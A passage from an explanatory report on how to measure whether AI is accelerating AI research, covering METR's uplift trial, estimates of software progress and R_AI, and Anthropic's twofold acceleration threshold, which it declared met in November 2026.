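| Anthropic's twofold criterion | Whether progress has doubled in speed, partly because of AI | About a year, or earlier if based on forecasts |

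In an uplift trial, researchers randomly decide for each task whether a developer may use AI. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes such a trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, although the developers thought the tools made them faster. The slowdown is more evidence that AI help didn't cause the acceleration of 2024.

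The trial also shows why opinions are a poor substitute for measurements. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

METR considers the method promising as an early warning, but a result about coding tasks doesn't show how much faster a company's research gets. Kwa, a METR researcher, tries to infer this from how much more code Anthropic produces. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. Even with instant coding, they could complete only twice as many projects. If they produced much more than twice as much code, either the other work also got faster or much of the extra code wasn't needed. Not all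 of Kwa's colleagues accept his assumptions or his conclusion.

Experiments at fixed compute also separate software progress from the effect of added compute. Ho and colleagues couldn't run such experiments on frontier models, so they estimated software progress from published models. They first used families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training method but differ in size, to estimate how much capability rises with compute. They then calculated how far later models exceeded what their compute alone would predict. On the paper's scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 would have remained if compute had stayed constant. But the range for the second figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so even a doubling in the rate of software progress would be hard to detect with this method.

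A company could do better by training a model every few months with its latest methods and the same amount of compute each time. The results would show how fast its software was improving, though not whether people or AI had found the improvements. To learn that, it would also have to vary its teams' access to AI at random. It would need a few larger training runs to check whether the improvements still work at full scale.

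According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI released data on a related measure in November 2026, the perplexity of its models after pretraining (the first main stage of training), and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It avoids the saturation of pass-or-fail tests, but outsiders would still need to know each model's compute to separate better software from more hardware. The data also leave out improvements made after pretraining.

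Burtsev recommends estimating R_AI by measuring both the gain in research productivity and the growing difficulty of research over successive development cycles. Two of the researchers behind the elasticity model, writing for METR, call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. Suppose a company could estimate R_AI once per cycle with a standard error of 0.3. If the true value were 1.2, the company would need nine independent estimates to put their average two standard errors above one, which would take four and a half years with half-year cycles. Tracking many separate improvements within each cycle could shorten the wait. No company appears to have published a series of R_AI estimates by early December 2026.

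### Anthropic's twofold criterion

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold for the pace of progress in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year, that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and that further acceleration seem likely if the trend continues. To judge the normal pace, Anthropic considers both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

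A company could meet this criterion without R_AI passing one, because with constant elasticities an R_AI of 0.5 is enough to double long-run growth. Feedback at that level is far too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, so the criterion is more useful as a warning but weaker as evidence of an intelligence explosion.

The acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 shows how long the evidence can take to build up. After about a year, METR's interval for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8, which was narrow enough to show that progress had accelerated but too wide to show whether its pace had doubled. The published estimates had also been rising. About six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at no less than 1.5, according to thezvi.

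Anthropic had said in its August risk report that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than two. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic thought they probably hadn't. Even people with access to internal data couldn't settle the question almost four months later.

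METR also had to establish what caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. This argument is reasonable, though the faster pace that began in 2024 also lasted, apparently without much help from AI. The case for AI as the main cause therefore depends on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

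On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Using forecasts makes sense when the other evidence arrives so late. Infobae reports that METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, however, because the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expects from them, or a date.
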